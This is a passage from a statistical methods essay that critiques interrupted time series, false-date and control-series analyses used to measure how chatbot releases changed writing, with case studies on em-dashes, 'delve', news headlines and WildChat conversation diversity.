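The earlier period could produce such jumps because the ratio more than doubled before anyone changed the pages, from 0.95 in July 2025 to 2.02 in October. Much of the rise came from a 39 percent fall in ChatGPT visits to the comparison pages over those months. A regression that fits one straight line to the whole half-year treats any departure from a steady rise as noise.

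Watanabe and Nakayashiki also tried several other specifications, which gave estimates between 1.8 and 2.3 and p-values of 0.001 or less. Starting the earlier period in September instead of July raised the estimate to 2.07 and lowered the p-value to 0.0002. These checks are less reassuring than they look because they all rely on the same few months of earlier data. They show that the jump persists under these other specifications, but only the false release dates show how often the series jumps on its own.

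However, each false date had fewer than 26 weeks of earlier data to project from, so the false jumps probably varied more than the real estimate would have by chance. This would make the test too strict, so its p-value of 0.16 is compatible with a real effect. The main conclusion is that half a year of volatile data is too little to determine whether the release had an effect, despite the regression's p-value of 0.001.

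### When the real change leaks into the false dates

Hubarava and Ineichen used false dates on a much larger scale in their study of scientific preprints. They measured five features of the abstracts, including the word "across", em-dashes and syllables per word, in each of four research fields. For each of the 20 combinations, they moved the break from November 2022 to January of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021 in turn, except in medicine, where the data were long enough only for 2021. The real date gave the largest slope change in 19 of the 20 combinations. The exception was syllables per word in statistics abstracts, where two of the false dates gave larger estimates.

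However, 64 of the 65 estimates for false release dates pointed in the same direction as the estimate for the real date. Hubarava and Ineichen attribute this to drift that already existed, but another possible explanation depends on where the data end.

If a researcher tests a false release date of January 2021 but keeps the data from after ChatGPT's release, a real change in November 2022 tilts the line fitted after the false date. Part of that change then appears as an effect of the false date. Hubarava and Ineichen describe refitting their models with the earlier dates but do not mention ending the data at the release, and their full series run to April 2026.

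A simple case shows how large such a leak can be. If a series is flat from January 2015 to October 2022 and then rises steadily until April 2026, false dates should give a slope change of zero. But when the model is fitted to the whole series, they give between 39 and 74 percent of the real slope change, as the last row of this table shows. The other rows give Hubarava and Ineichen's estimates for false dates in abstracts on artificial intelligence, as percentages of their estimates for the real date.

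| Slope change as a share of the real date's | Jan 2018 | Jan 2019 | Jan 2020 | Jan 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "across" | 49% | 60% | 69% | 79% |
| em-dash | 20% | 34% | 41% | 50% |
| syllables per word | 67% | 67% | 78% | 90% |
| maximum depth of sentence structure | 24% | 27% | 38% | 56% |
| "moreover" | 11% | 14% | 31% | 55% |
| Flat series with a leak | 39% | 47% | 59% | 74% |

The published estimates grow as the false date approaches the release, as they do in the flat series. In all 15 combinations outside medicine, January 2021 gave the largest of the four false estimates. Drift alone would not necessarily produce this pattern. If a trend had bent at a constant rate since 2015 and the data stopped at the release, every false date would give the same slope change.

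So the real change probably leaked into the results for the false dates. This comparison is only approximate, because Hubarava and Ineichen weight each month by its number of papers and divide by a standard deviation, and the calculation for the flat series does neither. The shares for em-dashes and "moreover" are all lower than the leak alone would produce, so there is little sign that either was already moving towards its later path. The shares for syllables per word are all higher than the leak alone would produce, which suggests that words in these abstracts were already lengthening at an increasing rate.

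The 19 of 20 result is still useful evidence about timing. If the writing had changed course in 2020, for example, a false date in that year would probably have given the largest estimate. But the result doesn't show how large a slope change the method finds when the true effect is zero, which is the purpose of false dates. To measure that, Hubarava and Ineichen would need to rerun the false dates on data that end in October 2022.

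*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) estimates how programmers changed after they adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. As a false-date check, it repeats the analysis with every developer's adoption date moved twelve months earlier, using only data from the months before the real date. The estimated effect on the number of programming languages a developer used was 2.53 in the real month of adoption and 0.003 in the false one.

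Czuma also tested a false release date of 30 June 2021, using only medRxiv papers from before ChatGPT. The share of Discussion sections with an em-dash rose by 0.13 percentage points across that date, with a 95 percent interval from −0.33 to 0.58. Across the real date it rose by 7.35 points. One false date is too few to give a useful p-value by ranking, but even the upper end of the interval is less than a tenth of the real change. Czuma's study of congressional press releases also found no increase at three false dates.

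### What a non-significant control date shows

Brogly and McElroy (2025), in *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, used the releases of earlier language models as false dates. They collected 451 million headlines and links from 26,212 news websites, covering September 2016 to June 2023, and measured 175 grammatical and subject features, such as pronoun use and mentions of people. They averaged each feature by day, which gave 708 points, and fitted separate segmented regressions for ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

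Brogly and McElroy expected to find little change after earlier models, which few people used. But many features changed significantly after GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and even after Gopher, which DeepMind announced in December 2021 and, as far as they know, never opened to the public. They therefore used GPT-3 (June 2020) and Gopher as control dates and sorted the features by statistical significance. They report that 44 features showed no lasting change after ChatGPT or Copilot. Another 91 did change, but were discarded because they had also changed after an earlier model. Only 13 changed after ChatGPT or Copilot but not at the control dates. Brogly and McElroy conclude that the chatbots may have had only a limited effect on headlines.

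Of the 104 features that seemed to respond to ChatGPT or Copilot, 91 were discarded because they also seemed to respond to a model that hardly anyone was using. A method that finds effects this often when there are none can't support much of a conclusion about ChatGPT.

The standard errors are probably part of the explanation. Brogly and McElroy used ordinary least squares without correcting for autocorrelation, because they had hundreds of models to fit. Each day's value averages roughly 640,000 headlines, so it has very little sampling noise. But a big news story can shift the language of headlines for weeks, which makes the uncorrected standard errors too small. June 2020 also fell in the first months of the pandemic, so headlines may well have changed then for reasons unrelated to GPT-3.

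Sorting features by whether they change significantly at a false date is a weak test, even with correct standard errors. Suppose a feature's slope change is 0.20 at the real date and 0.18 at the false date, each with a standard error of 0.10. The first estimate is 2.0 standard errors from zero, just significant at the 5 percent level, and the second is 1.8 standard errors from zero, which is not significant. The feature would count as having changed only after ChatGPT. But the estimates differ by 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.14 if they are independent, so there is no reason to think the slope change differed between the two dates.

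*A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) notes that, with few observations, failing to detect an effect at a false date doesn't show that there was none. It recommends an equivalence test, in which the researcher chooses in advance the largest false effect that would be harmless, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. In one of its simulated examples, an estimator's false effect was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.53), and the data also ruled out a false effect as large as the real one. Czuma's interval for the medRxiv papers meets a similar standard. Brogly and McElroy report only whether each feature was significant at the control dates, so a reader can't tell whether a nonsignificant feature was stable or measured too imprecisely for a change to be detected.

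The table of the 13 features has a column for the two control dates, and seven features are marked "Yes" at one of those dates. If "Yes" means a significant change, as it appears to, only six of the 13 showed no significant change at either date. Testing 175 features at the 5 percent level would flag about nine at any single date by chance.

The filter can also discard real effects of ChatGPT. A feature that was already drifting in 2020 and then changed much faster because of ChatGPT would be significant at both dates, and Brogly and McElroy would have discarded it. This is more likely if they fitted the Gopher regression to the whole series, because about seven of the 18 months after its break would then come after ChatGPT's release, and a real effect of ChatGPT could have made the Gopher date significant. It would be better to compare the sizes of the estimates for each feature and to end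 the control regressions before November 2022.

The 44 unchanged features also don't show that chatbots had no influence on headlines, because the data end only seven months after ChatGPT's release. In Czuma's sample of medRxiv papers, em-dashes appeared in 4.4 percent of Discussion sections in 2023, hardly more than before, then in 8.0 percent in 2024 and 20.3 percent in 2025.

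## Immediate level shifts and gradual change

Em-dashes in Czuma's sample of medRxiv papers hardly changed in the year after ChatGPT's release and then became several times more common. Other series may jump at once, or rise and then fall back. Researchers tend to find a sudden jump the most convincing, because most other influences on writing are slow. Fields grow, older authors retire and phrases come into fashion over years, so none of these would make a series jump in one particular month. If the jump comes in the month of a release, the release is the obvious explanation.

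Economists call this approach regression discontinuity in time. *Regression Discontinuity in Time* (Hausman and Rapson, 2017) reviews 14 published studies that used it, on subjects from air quality to car prices. Such studies typically depend on the assumption that everything else affecting the series changes smoothly across the date. A study of a model release also depends on the assumption that people's exposure to the model jumped on that date, and both assumptions are often doubtful.

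### How quickly exposure grows

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of text that people wrote with the help of language models between January 2022 and September 2024. It covers consumer complaints about financial companies, corporate press releases, job postings and United Nations press releases. The method estimates a share for a whole collection of texts and does not classify individual ones.

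In consumer complaints and corporate press releases, the estimated share of AI-written text began to rise three to four months after ChatGPT's release, rather than jumping in December 2022. The share in complaints climbed from a false-positive level of 1.5 percent to 15.3 percent by August 2023, then more slowly to 17.7 percent a year later. On Newswire, a press release distribution service, it peaked at 24.3 percent in December 2023 and was still 23.8 percent the following September. In job postings from small firms, the share began to rise after five months and levelled off in mid-2023. Liang and colleagues note that newer models may write text that is harder to detect, so some of the levelling off may be an artefact.

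Publication adds a further delay. Liang and colleagues also looked at patent applications, but patent offices usually publish them 18 months after filing, so too few appeared during the study period to support a conclusion. A series of journal articles dated by publication would also lag behind the writing, though usually by less.

A company that adds an AI tool to its own website may not give everyone access on the same day. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examines a petition site that ran A/B tests of its built-in AI writing tool before the full launch, showing it to some visitors and not to others. The researchers did not know how the test period differed from the launch, so they could not interpret changes between the two. Instead, they looked for a change in slope from the start of testing, because they expected gradual testing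 to have a gradual effect.

If people take months to adopt a tool, the absence of a jump at its release is weak evidence against an effect. A jump in the first month is suspicious, because few people were using the tool yet. For example, Sourati and colleagues estimated a sudden drop in the variety of Patch news articles at the release date. Chatbots would be a more plausible cause if the drop had come in the spring or summer of 2023.

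If people adopt a model gradually, its effect on the text should also be gradual. But slow changes in who writes and what they write about can produce the same pattern, which makes it hard to tell whether the model caused it.

### The shapes an effect can take

The tutorial by Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrates six shapes of effect. Some are permanent, such as a step, a change in slope, or a delayed change in slope, and others are temporary. *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, a guide to a related method, calls a permanent jump a step, a steady climb a ramp, and a brief jump that returns to the old level a pulse.

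The standard segmented regression allows only a jump and a change in slope, both at the release date. Suppose a series was flat before a release, and the release had no effect for 12 months because nobody in the community was using the model yet. The series then rose by 0.1 a month for 24 months. The regression fits one straight line to the 36 months after the release. That line rises by 0.076 a month and starts 0.57 below the old level. It runs below the data at both ends and above them in the middle. The estimated level shift is therefore −0.57, although the series never fell.

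The size of this false drop depends on when the researcher stops collecting data. It is zero after 12 months, −0.34 after 24, −0.57 after 36 and, if the climb continues, −0.71 after 48. An estimate of what happened on the release date should not depend on what people wrote four years later.

The next table gives the regression results for this series and four others. Each series is flat before the release, has 36 months of data after it, and contains no random variation.

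| Shape | What the series did after the release | Estimated level shift | Estimated slope change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Rose by 1 at once and stayed there | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ramp | Rose by 0.1 a month from the first month | 0 | 0.100 |
| Delayed ramp | Did nothing for 12 months, then rose by 0.1 a month | −0.57 | 0.076 |
| Adoption and plateau | Did nothing for 4 months, rose by 1.5 over 5 months, then stayed there | 0.61 | 0.034 |
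| Rise and fall | Rose by 0.1 a month for 15 months, fell back over the next 15, then stayed at the old level | 1.00 | −0.020 |

The series that rose and fell has the same estimated level shift as the series that jumped, even though it rose by only 0.1 in its first month. The adoption curve, which resembles what Liang and colleagues found, also appears to jump at the release, although it did not change for four months afterward. A level shift from a segmented regression is therefore not enough to show that a series jumped, and the researcher also has to look at the months on either side of the release.

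A regression can recover the delayed ramp exactly if it has a term that stays at zero until month 12 and then counts the months, but the researcher has to know to choose month 12. Trying ten different delays and reporting the best one raises the chance of a false positive. If the tests were independent and each used the 5 percent level, at least one would be significant about 40 percent of the time when there was no real effect. The actual rate is lower because the tests share most of their data, but it is still well above 5 percent.

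Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise fixing the shape in advance, which avoids this problem. Where little is known about an intervention, they suggest exploring other data to find a plausible shape. For a release study, these data could be surveys of when people in the community began using chatbots, or estimates like those of Liang and colleagues for similar texts. But the right delay for one community can be badly wrong for another, as press releases from the US Congress show.

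### Em-dashes in Congress

Corporate and United Nations press releases contained a substantial share of AI-assisted text by the end of 2023. If congressional offices had adopted chatbots at the same speed, and the chatbots had favoured em-dashes, em-dashes should have become more common in the offices' press releases that year. Czuma counted them in press releases from 480 offices. The table gives the number of unspaced em-dashes per 1,000 characters in each quarter.

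| Year | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.088 | 0.104 |
| 2022 | 0.105 | 0.117 | 0.108 | 0.081 |
| 2023 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.095 | 0.101 |
| 2024 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.121 | 0.130 |
| 2025 | 0.193 | 0.241 | 0.215 | 0.218 |

The level-shift ratio for this series was 0.76, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 0.96, so the regression estimated a statistically significant drop at ChatGPT's release. Yet the observed frequency rose from 0.081 in the last quarter of 2022 to 0.111 in the first quarter of 2023. The false drop has the same cause as the one in the delayed ramp. A second version of the regression, fitted to the 20 quarterly totals, gave almost the same ratio (0.78), but with an interval from 0.53 to 1.15.

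The slope-change ratio of 1.43, or growth of about 45 percent a year, also describes the series poorly, because growth was about 1 percent in 2023, 11 percent in 2024 and 87 percent in 2025. The frequency levelled off after the second quarter of 2025. The series looks most like a step that came two years late, and extending the fitted curve into 2026 would predict a further steep rise that the last three quarters do not support.

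Czuma registered the main analysis before calculating any results. It compared the average frequency before and after the release, and counted a change as important only if the ratio was at least 1.5 and the increase at least 0.05. The ratio was 1.55 and the increase 0.056. But the registration did not specify how to combine the later years. Czuma pooled all the text, which gives 2025 more weight because it had 48,489 releases, compared with 30,222 in 2023. A simple average of the yearly frequencies gives a ratio of 1.43 and an increase of 0.044, which fails both tests. The two averages differ because the later period combines two years of almost no change with one year in which the frequency nearly doubled. If the frequency had jumped in December 2022 and stayed at the new level, they would have agreed.

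Czuma also fitted the segmented regression only after seeing the yearly figures. Press releases often open with a place line such as "WASHINGTON —", which the program had to remove. The registered plan allowed leftover place lines in at most 2 percent of releases, but about 5 percent had them, so Czuma calls the interpretation exploratory. This failure probably matters little, because the leftover dashes mostly have spaces around them, which excludes them from the main measure, and they were more common in 2021 than in 2025.

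### What the checks on the Congress series rule out

Czuma's three false release dates were June 2021, January 2022 and June 2022. The ratios of later to earlier em-dash frequency were 0.99, 1.06 and 0.94, and none of the three intervals extended above 1.33. Em-dash use was therefore probably not rising steeply before ChatGPT. These results cannot show whether something other than chatbots caused the rise in 2025, because all three dates fall before the end of 2022.

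En-dash rates help to test whether a change in software caused the rise in em-dashes. If a new program had caused it by converting en-dashes to em-dashes, about a third of en-dashes would have disappeared, because em-dashes rose by 0.10 per 1,000 characters. En-dashes fell only from 0.29 per 1,000 characters in 2024 to 0.28 in 2025.

The same check with hyphens is much weaker, although Czuma gives it more prominence. Hyphens are so common, at about 2.7 per 1,000 characters, that converting enough of them to em-dashes to explain the whole rise in em-dashes would remove only a few percent of them. Their frequency fell by 0.08 between 2024 and 2025, which is close to the rise in em-dashes, but it had moved by 0.21 between 2022 and 2023 for no known reason. Czuma found no fall in hyphens between the period before the release and the whole period after it, but that comparison cannot exclude a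 small conversion in 2025 alone.

The most serious alternative explanation is political, because a new Congress and a new administration took office in January 2025, exactly when the frequency jumped. Offices hire new staff at such times and may change how they write. New offices joining the data don't fully explain the jump, because the frequency in the 224 offices present in every year rose from 0.103 to 0.192. Among continuing offices, Democrats and Republicans both increased their use by a factor of about 1.9. A change in one party's habits is therefore unlikely to explain the jump, but both parties could have replaced staff or changed their tone at the same time.

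A new Congress should not affect how medical researchers punctuate, yet most of the rise in the medRxiv papers also came in 2025. Czuma also found that em-dashes increased more in the Discussion sections, where authors write the most free prose, than in the Results sections of the same papers. A change in word-processing software should have affected both sections about equally. The similar timing in two unrelated groups of writers suggests a shared cause, and AI tools are a better candidate than an election.

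It is less clear why the shared cause acted two years after ChatGPT's release. Czuma suggests that models became good enough for routine office work only in 2024 and 2025. But words typical of language models were already becoming more common in the congressional releases in 2023 and 2024, before dashes did, which suggests that some staff were using chatbots by then.

The models may be part of the answer, because they differ widely in how often they use em-dashes. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tested twelve models. When told to suppress formatting, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still produced 9.10 em-dashes per 1,000 words, its later GPT-5.4 produced 0.29, and Meta's Llama produced none. Staff who had used chatbots since 2023 could therefore have started producing many more em-dashes simply by switching models. A release date marks the start of exposure to chatbots, but exposure to a particular marker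 may start much later, and may end when a developer changes the model's style.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

"Delve" became more common soon after ChatGPT's release, then declined while people kept using chatbots. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked the word in 1.29 million arXiv abstracts from January 2018 to December 2024. "Delve" and "showcasing" were most common from January to March 2024. From April, these and several similar words became less common, while "significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, continued to become more common.

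Geng and Trotta attribute the decline to embarrassment. In March and April 2024, several papers listed words that suggested AI-written text, including "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing". Authors who read about these lists could have removed the words from their abstracts or told the chatbot to avoid them. When Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using four such words, the words became less frequent but did not disappear. "Significant" may have escaped the decline because it is too ordinary to seem suspicious, and because the paper that listed it got much less attention.

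Other researchers had suggested that the decline happened because OpenAI's GPT-4o used these words less. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began in April, before GPT-4o came out in May. This is a good argument that GPT-4o did not start the decline, but it does not rule out earlier updates, such as the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI dated 25 January 2024. GPT-4o may also have contributed to the decline from the summer onwards.

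*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) gives two further explanations for why these words have different histories. "Delve" and "showcase" may seem less academic than "underscore", so authors may be more likely to replace them, or models may avoid them in text they recognise as academic. In that study of full papers, "underscore" was the most frequent of the words associated with language models.

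Hubarava and Ineichen's estimates of slope changes did not capture the rise of "delve" because the word later declined. Their estimates for abstracts on artificial intelligence show the opposite problem for em-dashes. These estimates are given here in standard deviations of each feature before the release.

| Feature | Average excess over the projection, 2023–2024 | Slope change per year, to April 2026 |
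|---|---|---|
| "delve" | 12.90 | −5.52 (not significant) |
| "across" | 3.50 | 6.10 |
| em-dash | −0.21 (not significant) | 2.35 |

Em-dashes were no more common than projected in 2023 and 2024, but their slope rose because the increase came afterwards. A study that ended in 2024 would have identified "delve" and missed the em-dash, while one that looked only for a lasting change in slope would have identified the em-dash and missed "delve". "Across" kept rising and shows an effect on both its level in 2023 and 2024 and its slope.

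A model release may have made "delve" more common and publicity may then have made it less common, so the word's decline does not mean that researchers stopped using chatbots. Geng and Trotta recommend measuring the influence of language models with more common words, which authors are less likely to notice and remove.

### When something else jumps

The smoothness assumption can fail for ordinary reasons. Hausman and Rapson give the example of a pollution rule that takes effect on a Monday. Traffic and industry change abruptly between Sunday and Monday every week, so air quality would change even if the rule had no effect. Thirteen of the 14 studies they reviewed included controls for such abrupt changes. Text can also change abruptly around conference deadlines, academic terms and elections, and a release may fall near any of them.

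Using only data close to the release date can help exclude other changes, but a few weeks of data contain little information. Hausman and Rapson showed this by adding an artificial drop of 0.2 at random dates to daily ozone readings from 108 monitors, then trying to recover it. With a flexible curve fitted to eight years of data, the estimates averaged −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.11 across monitors and dates. With only 30 days on either side, they averaged −0.19, but the standard deviation was 0.29, larger than the drop.

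The longer window can bias the estimate if the effect does not last. When Hausman and Rapson made the artificial drop disappear after one year, the estimate from the eight-year curve averaged −0.27, although the true initial drop was 0.2 and the long-run effect was zero. The flexible curve exaggerated the jump because it bent to follow the recovery. The 30-day estimate stayed at −0.19. Polynomial curves therefore do not solve the problem of fitting a straight line through a delayed ramp, because they can also produce a false jump.

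People may also act before the date. A power company might install equipment before a rule requires it, which would hide part of the effect. Hausman and Rapson recommend a "donut" test, which leaves out the observations nearest the date to see whether the estimate changes. They also recommend placebo tests, which apply the same regression to false dates and to places the rule did not affect. Only four of the 14 studies reported a placebo test, and only two a donut test. In their view, even passing every test does not establish the effect, and a study of a single series is closer to a before-and-after comparison than to a randomised trial.

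### A sharp switch on WildChat

Exposure to a new model can jump if a website replaces its old model on a known day. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used such switches to test their suspicion that a feedback loop between chatbots and users makes people's ideas more alike and could eventually fix false beliefs in place. In this loop, developers train models partly on what users write, the models pass those views back to users, and developers train the next model on the result.

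Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a record of conversations on a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. It holds 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users and covers about a year. For most of their tests, they excluded 97,809 conversations that looked automated. On known dates, the site changed the version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 that it served. They had enough data to study three of these switches, and they predicted that the diversity of users' own messages would turn downward after each.

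To measure diversity, they used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup". They then built a tree by grouping similar concepts into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones, until one cluster contained everything. Their main analysis used only the 2.5 percent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

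Lineage diversity, their main measure, starts from two concepts u and v picked at random from the messages. If the smallest cluster containing both is large, the two have little in common. The formula is

D = 1 − log(E[ |T| / |T(u,v)| ]) / log |T|

where |T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree, |T(u,v)| is the number in the smallest cluster that contains both, and E is the average over random pairs. Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If every pair has only the whole tree in common, the ratio is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and D is 1. If every pair shares a cluster of 1,000 concepts, the ratio is 1,000 and D is 0.5. If all the messages repeat one concept, D is 0.

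Because the formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, a few close pairs can dominate the result. Suppose 99 of every 100 pairs are completely unrelated and the other is the same concept twice. The average ratio is then about 10,000 and D is 0.33, lower than the 0.5 for a collection whose concepts all lie in one small part of the tree. A modest increase in repeated topics could therefore look like a large loss of diversity. Qiu and colleagues had removed conversations whose first 75 characters matched those of more than 75 others, but people can repeat a topic in different words.

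They tested their prediction with a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden change in slope, or kink, at a known point. They fitted one polynomial curve to the period before each switch and another to the period after it, then tested whether the slopes differed where the curves met. They argued that "confounders almost always change smoothly", so only the switch should produce a kink. A kink is reasonable to expect if a model's influence builds up over repeated conversations, but it is harder to establish than a jump because a smooth trend that bends can look like a kink if the curves on either side fit it badly.

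### Mixed results on WildChat

The main measure turned downward at all three switches, each time significantly at the 5 percent level. Qiu and colleagues repeated the test with five other measures, including lineage diversity for all concepts and a simpler measure of how evenly messages were spread over topics. The results agreed well for one GPT-4 switch and for the earlier of the two GPT-3.5 switches. For the later GPT-3.5 switch, to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, only two of the six measures fell significantly, and the evenness of topics rose slightly (p = 0.06).

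Trends over the whole year were also inconsistent. The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, but they say this would not fully explain the difference.

Changes in who was using the site could also have caused the kinks, so Qiu and colleagues ran a second set of regressions on the most active 1 percent of users, comparing each person's messages over time. They estimated the effect of the number of version switches that had already happened, controlling for date, language, conversation length and several other factors. All six measures gave a negative estimate, but only two were significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.030). The main measure, from 181 users, had p = 0.07, and another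 had p = 0.98. None had a p-value below about 0.008, the threshold under the usual correction for six tests.

These regressions also measure a step in diversity, because the count of past switches rises by one on each switch date and otherwise stays constant, whereas the kink design measures a change in slope. If a user's diversity began to decline gradually after a switch, the kink model would fit well and the step model would fit poorly. The two analyses therefore support each other less directly than they appear to.

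### Why a drop after a switch is hard to interpret

Even a clear kink would not show that the training loop caused it. A new version may give longer answers, refuse different requests or be better at programming, any of which could change what people ask about next. Qiu and colleagues predicted the drop because newer versions are trained on newer user data, but they could not compare a version trained on that data with an otherwise similar version trained without it. The developer may not have trained on these particular conversations, but the paper's argument requires only that WildChat users resemble ChatGPT users in general.

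Exposure may also have jumped less on the switch dates than it appears, because the site usually switched some time after OpenAI had released the new version, and people who also used OpenAI's own services could already have been talking to it. Qiu and colleagues argue that rival companies did not release models on the same dates, which rules out one possible cause of a kink but not changes to the website itself, such as new limits on use.

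Qiu and colleagues cite Hausman and Rapson's warnings about changes that coincide with a date, describe their results as early-stage evidence and write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". They recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own users. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some people but not others.

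The WildChat study also has no control series, such as conversations on a similar site that kept its old model. The petition study has one because the company left some countries out of its tests. Once testing began, the trends in vocabulary diversity, reading level and petition length turned upward in the countries with the AI tool but not in those without it. The trend in petition outcomes turned upward in both groups, so a researcher who followed only the countries with the tool could have credited it with that improvement too.

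## What a control series adds

The countries without the petition site's AI tool supplied a control series, which is a second series measured in the same way over the same months. Bottomley, Scott and Isham (2019), in *Analysing Interrupted Time Series with a Control*, set two conditions for a good control: the event under study (here, the release) must not affect it, and whatever else affects the studied series must affect the control too.

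In one analysis, *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* uses Australia as the control for the United States, Great Britain and Canada. The analysis covers 279,131 petitions from the 65 weeks before the tool's introduction and the 11 weeks after it. The researchers chose Australia because its trends before the tool were similar enough to those of the other three countries. Australians could still write petitions with a chatbot outside the site, so the comparison estimates the effect of the built-in tool rather than that of chatbots in general.

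In a medical trial, the control group should resemble the treated group in everything except the treatment. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2018), in *The use of controls in interrupted time series studies*, argue that resemblance matters less in a time series, because the earlier months provide a projection of what would have happened without the intervention. The control series is used to detect the effects of other events near the date of the intervention. One study they cite measured the effect of a national ban on smoking in high schools by comparing people aged 12 to 18 with people aged 19 to 24. Age affects smoking, so the older group would be a poor control in a trial. It is still useful in a time series, because other events, such as a rise in cigarette prices, would affect both groups.

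The control must also be free of other events that could change it around the time of the release. If moderators of a control forum ban a type of post that month, the control drops and the studied forum seems to have risen by comparison. Even a good control can't show how an effect came about. Canadian provinces that made cycle helmets compulsory could have had fewer head injuries because helmets protect people or because fewer people cycled, and comparing them with provinces that had no such law wouldn't show which.

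For text, the usual candidates are words that chatbots do not favour, counted in the same documents, and communities that use chatbots less.

### The controlled equation

Researchers usually fit both series in one regression, with an indicator Z that is 1 for the studied series and 0 for the control. Linden (2026), in *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis*, gives the standard form. In the notation of the single-series equation, it is:

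y(t) = b0 + b1·t + b2·D + b3·(t − T0)·D + b4·Z + b5·Z·t + b6·Z·D + b7·Z·(t − T0)·D + error

For the control, Z is 0 and the last four coefficients drop out, so b0 to b3 now describe the control's starting level, trend, level shift and slope change. Coefficients b4 to b7 measure how the studied series differs from the control. b4 is the gap between the two lines at month 0, and b5 is the difference between their pre-release trends.

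The last two coefficients, b6 and b7, estimate the release's effect. The differential level shift, b6, is how much more the studied series jumped at the release date than the control did. The differential slope change, b7, is how much more its slope changed than the control's. The estimated effect m months after the release is b6 + b7·m.

Suppose we add a control series to the earlier worked example. The control followed 8 + 0.10·t for the same 24 months, then jumped by 0.5 and rose by an extra 0.05 a month.

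| | Studied series | Control series | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at month 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 (b4) |
| Pre-release trend | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 (b5) |
| Level shift | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 (b6) |
| Slope change per month | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 (b7) |
| Departure from trend in month 36 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

Adding the control lowers the estimated effect in month 36 from 3.9 to 2.8, because the control departed from its own trend by 1.1. The researcher assumes that the release did not affect the control, so something else must have caused that departure. The researcher also assumes that this other cause moved the studied series by the same amount.

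A control can make the estimate more or less precise. If the monthly deviations of the two series have equal variance and are uncorrelated, the difference between the series has twice the variance of either one, so the standard error is about 1.4 times as large. If the deviations have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is the same as for a single series, and a higher correlation makes it smaller. A control that follows the same news and seasons as the studied series therefore removes noise as well as bias.

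### Parallel trends or a constant drift

Difference-in-differences is a simpler way to use a control. The researcher takes the change in the studied series' average from before the release to after it and subtracts the change in the control's average. In the worked example, the studied series' average rose by 4.60 and the control's by 2.63, which leaves about 1.98. The controlled regression gives the same average effect over the twelve months.

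The two methods agree here because both series rose by 0.10 a month before the release. Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the release the gap between the two series would have stayed the same. If the control had been rising by only 0.05 a month, with the same jump and the same extra slope, difference-in-differences would give 2.88, which wrongly includes 0.90 from the drift that already existed between the series. The controlled regression would still give 1.98, because b5 accounts for the drift.

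However, the regression relies on the drift continuing at the same rate. Suppose the gap would have stopped widening at the release date for reasons unrelated to the release. In month 36, the controlled regression would understate the effect by 0.60, and difference-in-differences would overstate it by 0.58. The researcher could not detect this change in the drift from data collected before the release.

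Fry and Hatfield (2020) examined comparative interrupted time series and difference-in-differences, two designs that different disciplines tend to treat as rivals. They showed algebraically that the most flexible versions are the same method. If researchers let the gap between the groups change at a constant rate and estimate a separate effect for every month after the event, the two designs produce identical estimates. The estimates differ only when researchers add a restriction, such as a constant gap between the series or a straight line after the event.

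Fry and Hatfield reanalysed three published studies to see how much these restrictions matter. One study compared two counties to test whether expanding Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, reduced re-arrests among people who had been in county jails. The gap between the counties was already widening before the expansion. At the midpoint of the period after the expansion, the difference-in-differences model that assumed a constant gap gave an effect 84 percent smaller than the other methods did.

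In a study of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, the groups had moved together before the expansion, so it was reasonable to assume a constant gap between them. But the effect grew along a curve. The controlled regression with straight lines estimated that prescriptions fell by 66.8 in the first quarter and then rose by 25.4 a quarter, while the more flexible methods gave clearly different results at the beginning and end of the period. The same kind of initial drop appeared in the congressional em-dashes, and adding a control does not prevent it. People take up chatbots gradually, which is a good reason to start a release study with the flexible version, as Fry and Hatfield advise.

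### Subtracting the control

Bottomley and colleagues recommend an even simpler procedure: subtract the control from the studied series month by month and fit the regression to the difference. If an unknown background trend g(t) moves both series equally, the studied series is a constant plus g(t) plus the effect, and the control is a constant plus g(t), so subtraction removes g(t) whatever its shape. The researcher then doesn't have to choose between a straight line and a growth curve for the background trend, a choice that often can't be settled from a single series.

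Subtracting the control requires shared influences to change both series by the same amount, but word frequencies often change by similar percentages instead. If a popular topic raises both words in the worked example by 10 percent, the studied word goes from 10 to 11 and the control from 8 to 8.8, so subtraction leaves a false effect of 0.2. Using the ratio of the series, or the difference of their logarithms, solves this. Watanabe and Nakayashiki used such a ratio for their web traffic. For counts, Bottomley and colleagues show that a Poisson regression can include the control as an offset, a term whose coefficient the researcher fixes at 1.

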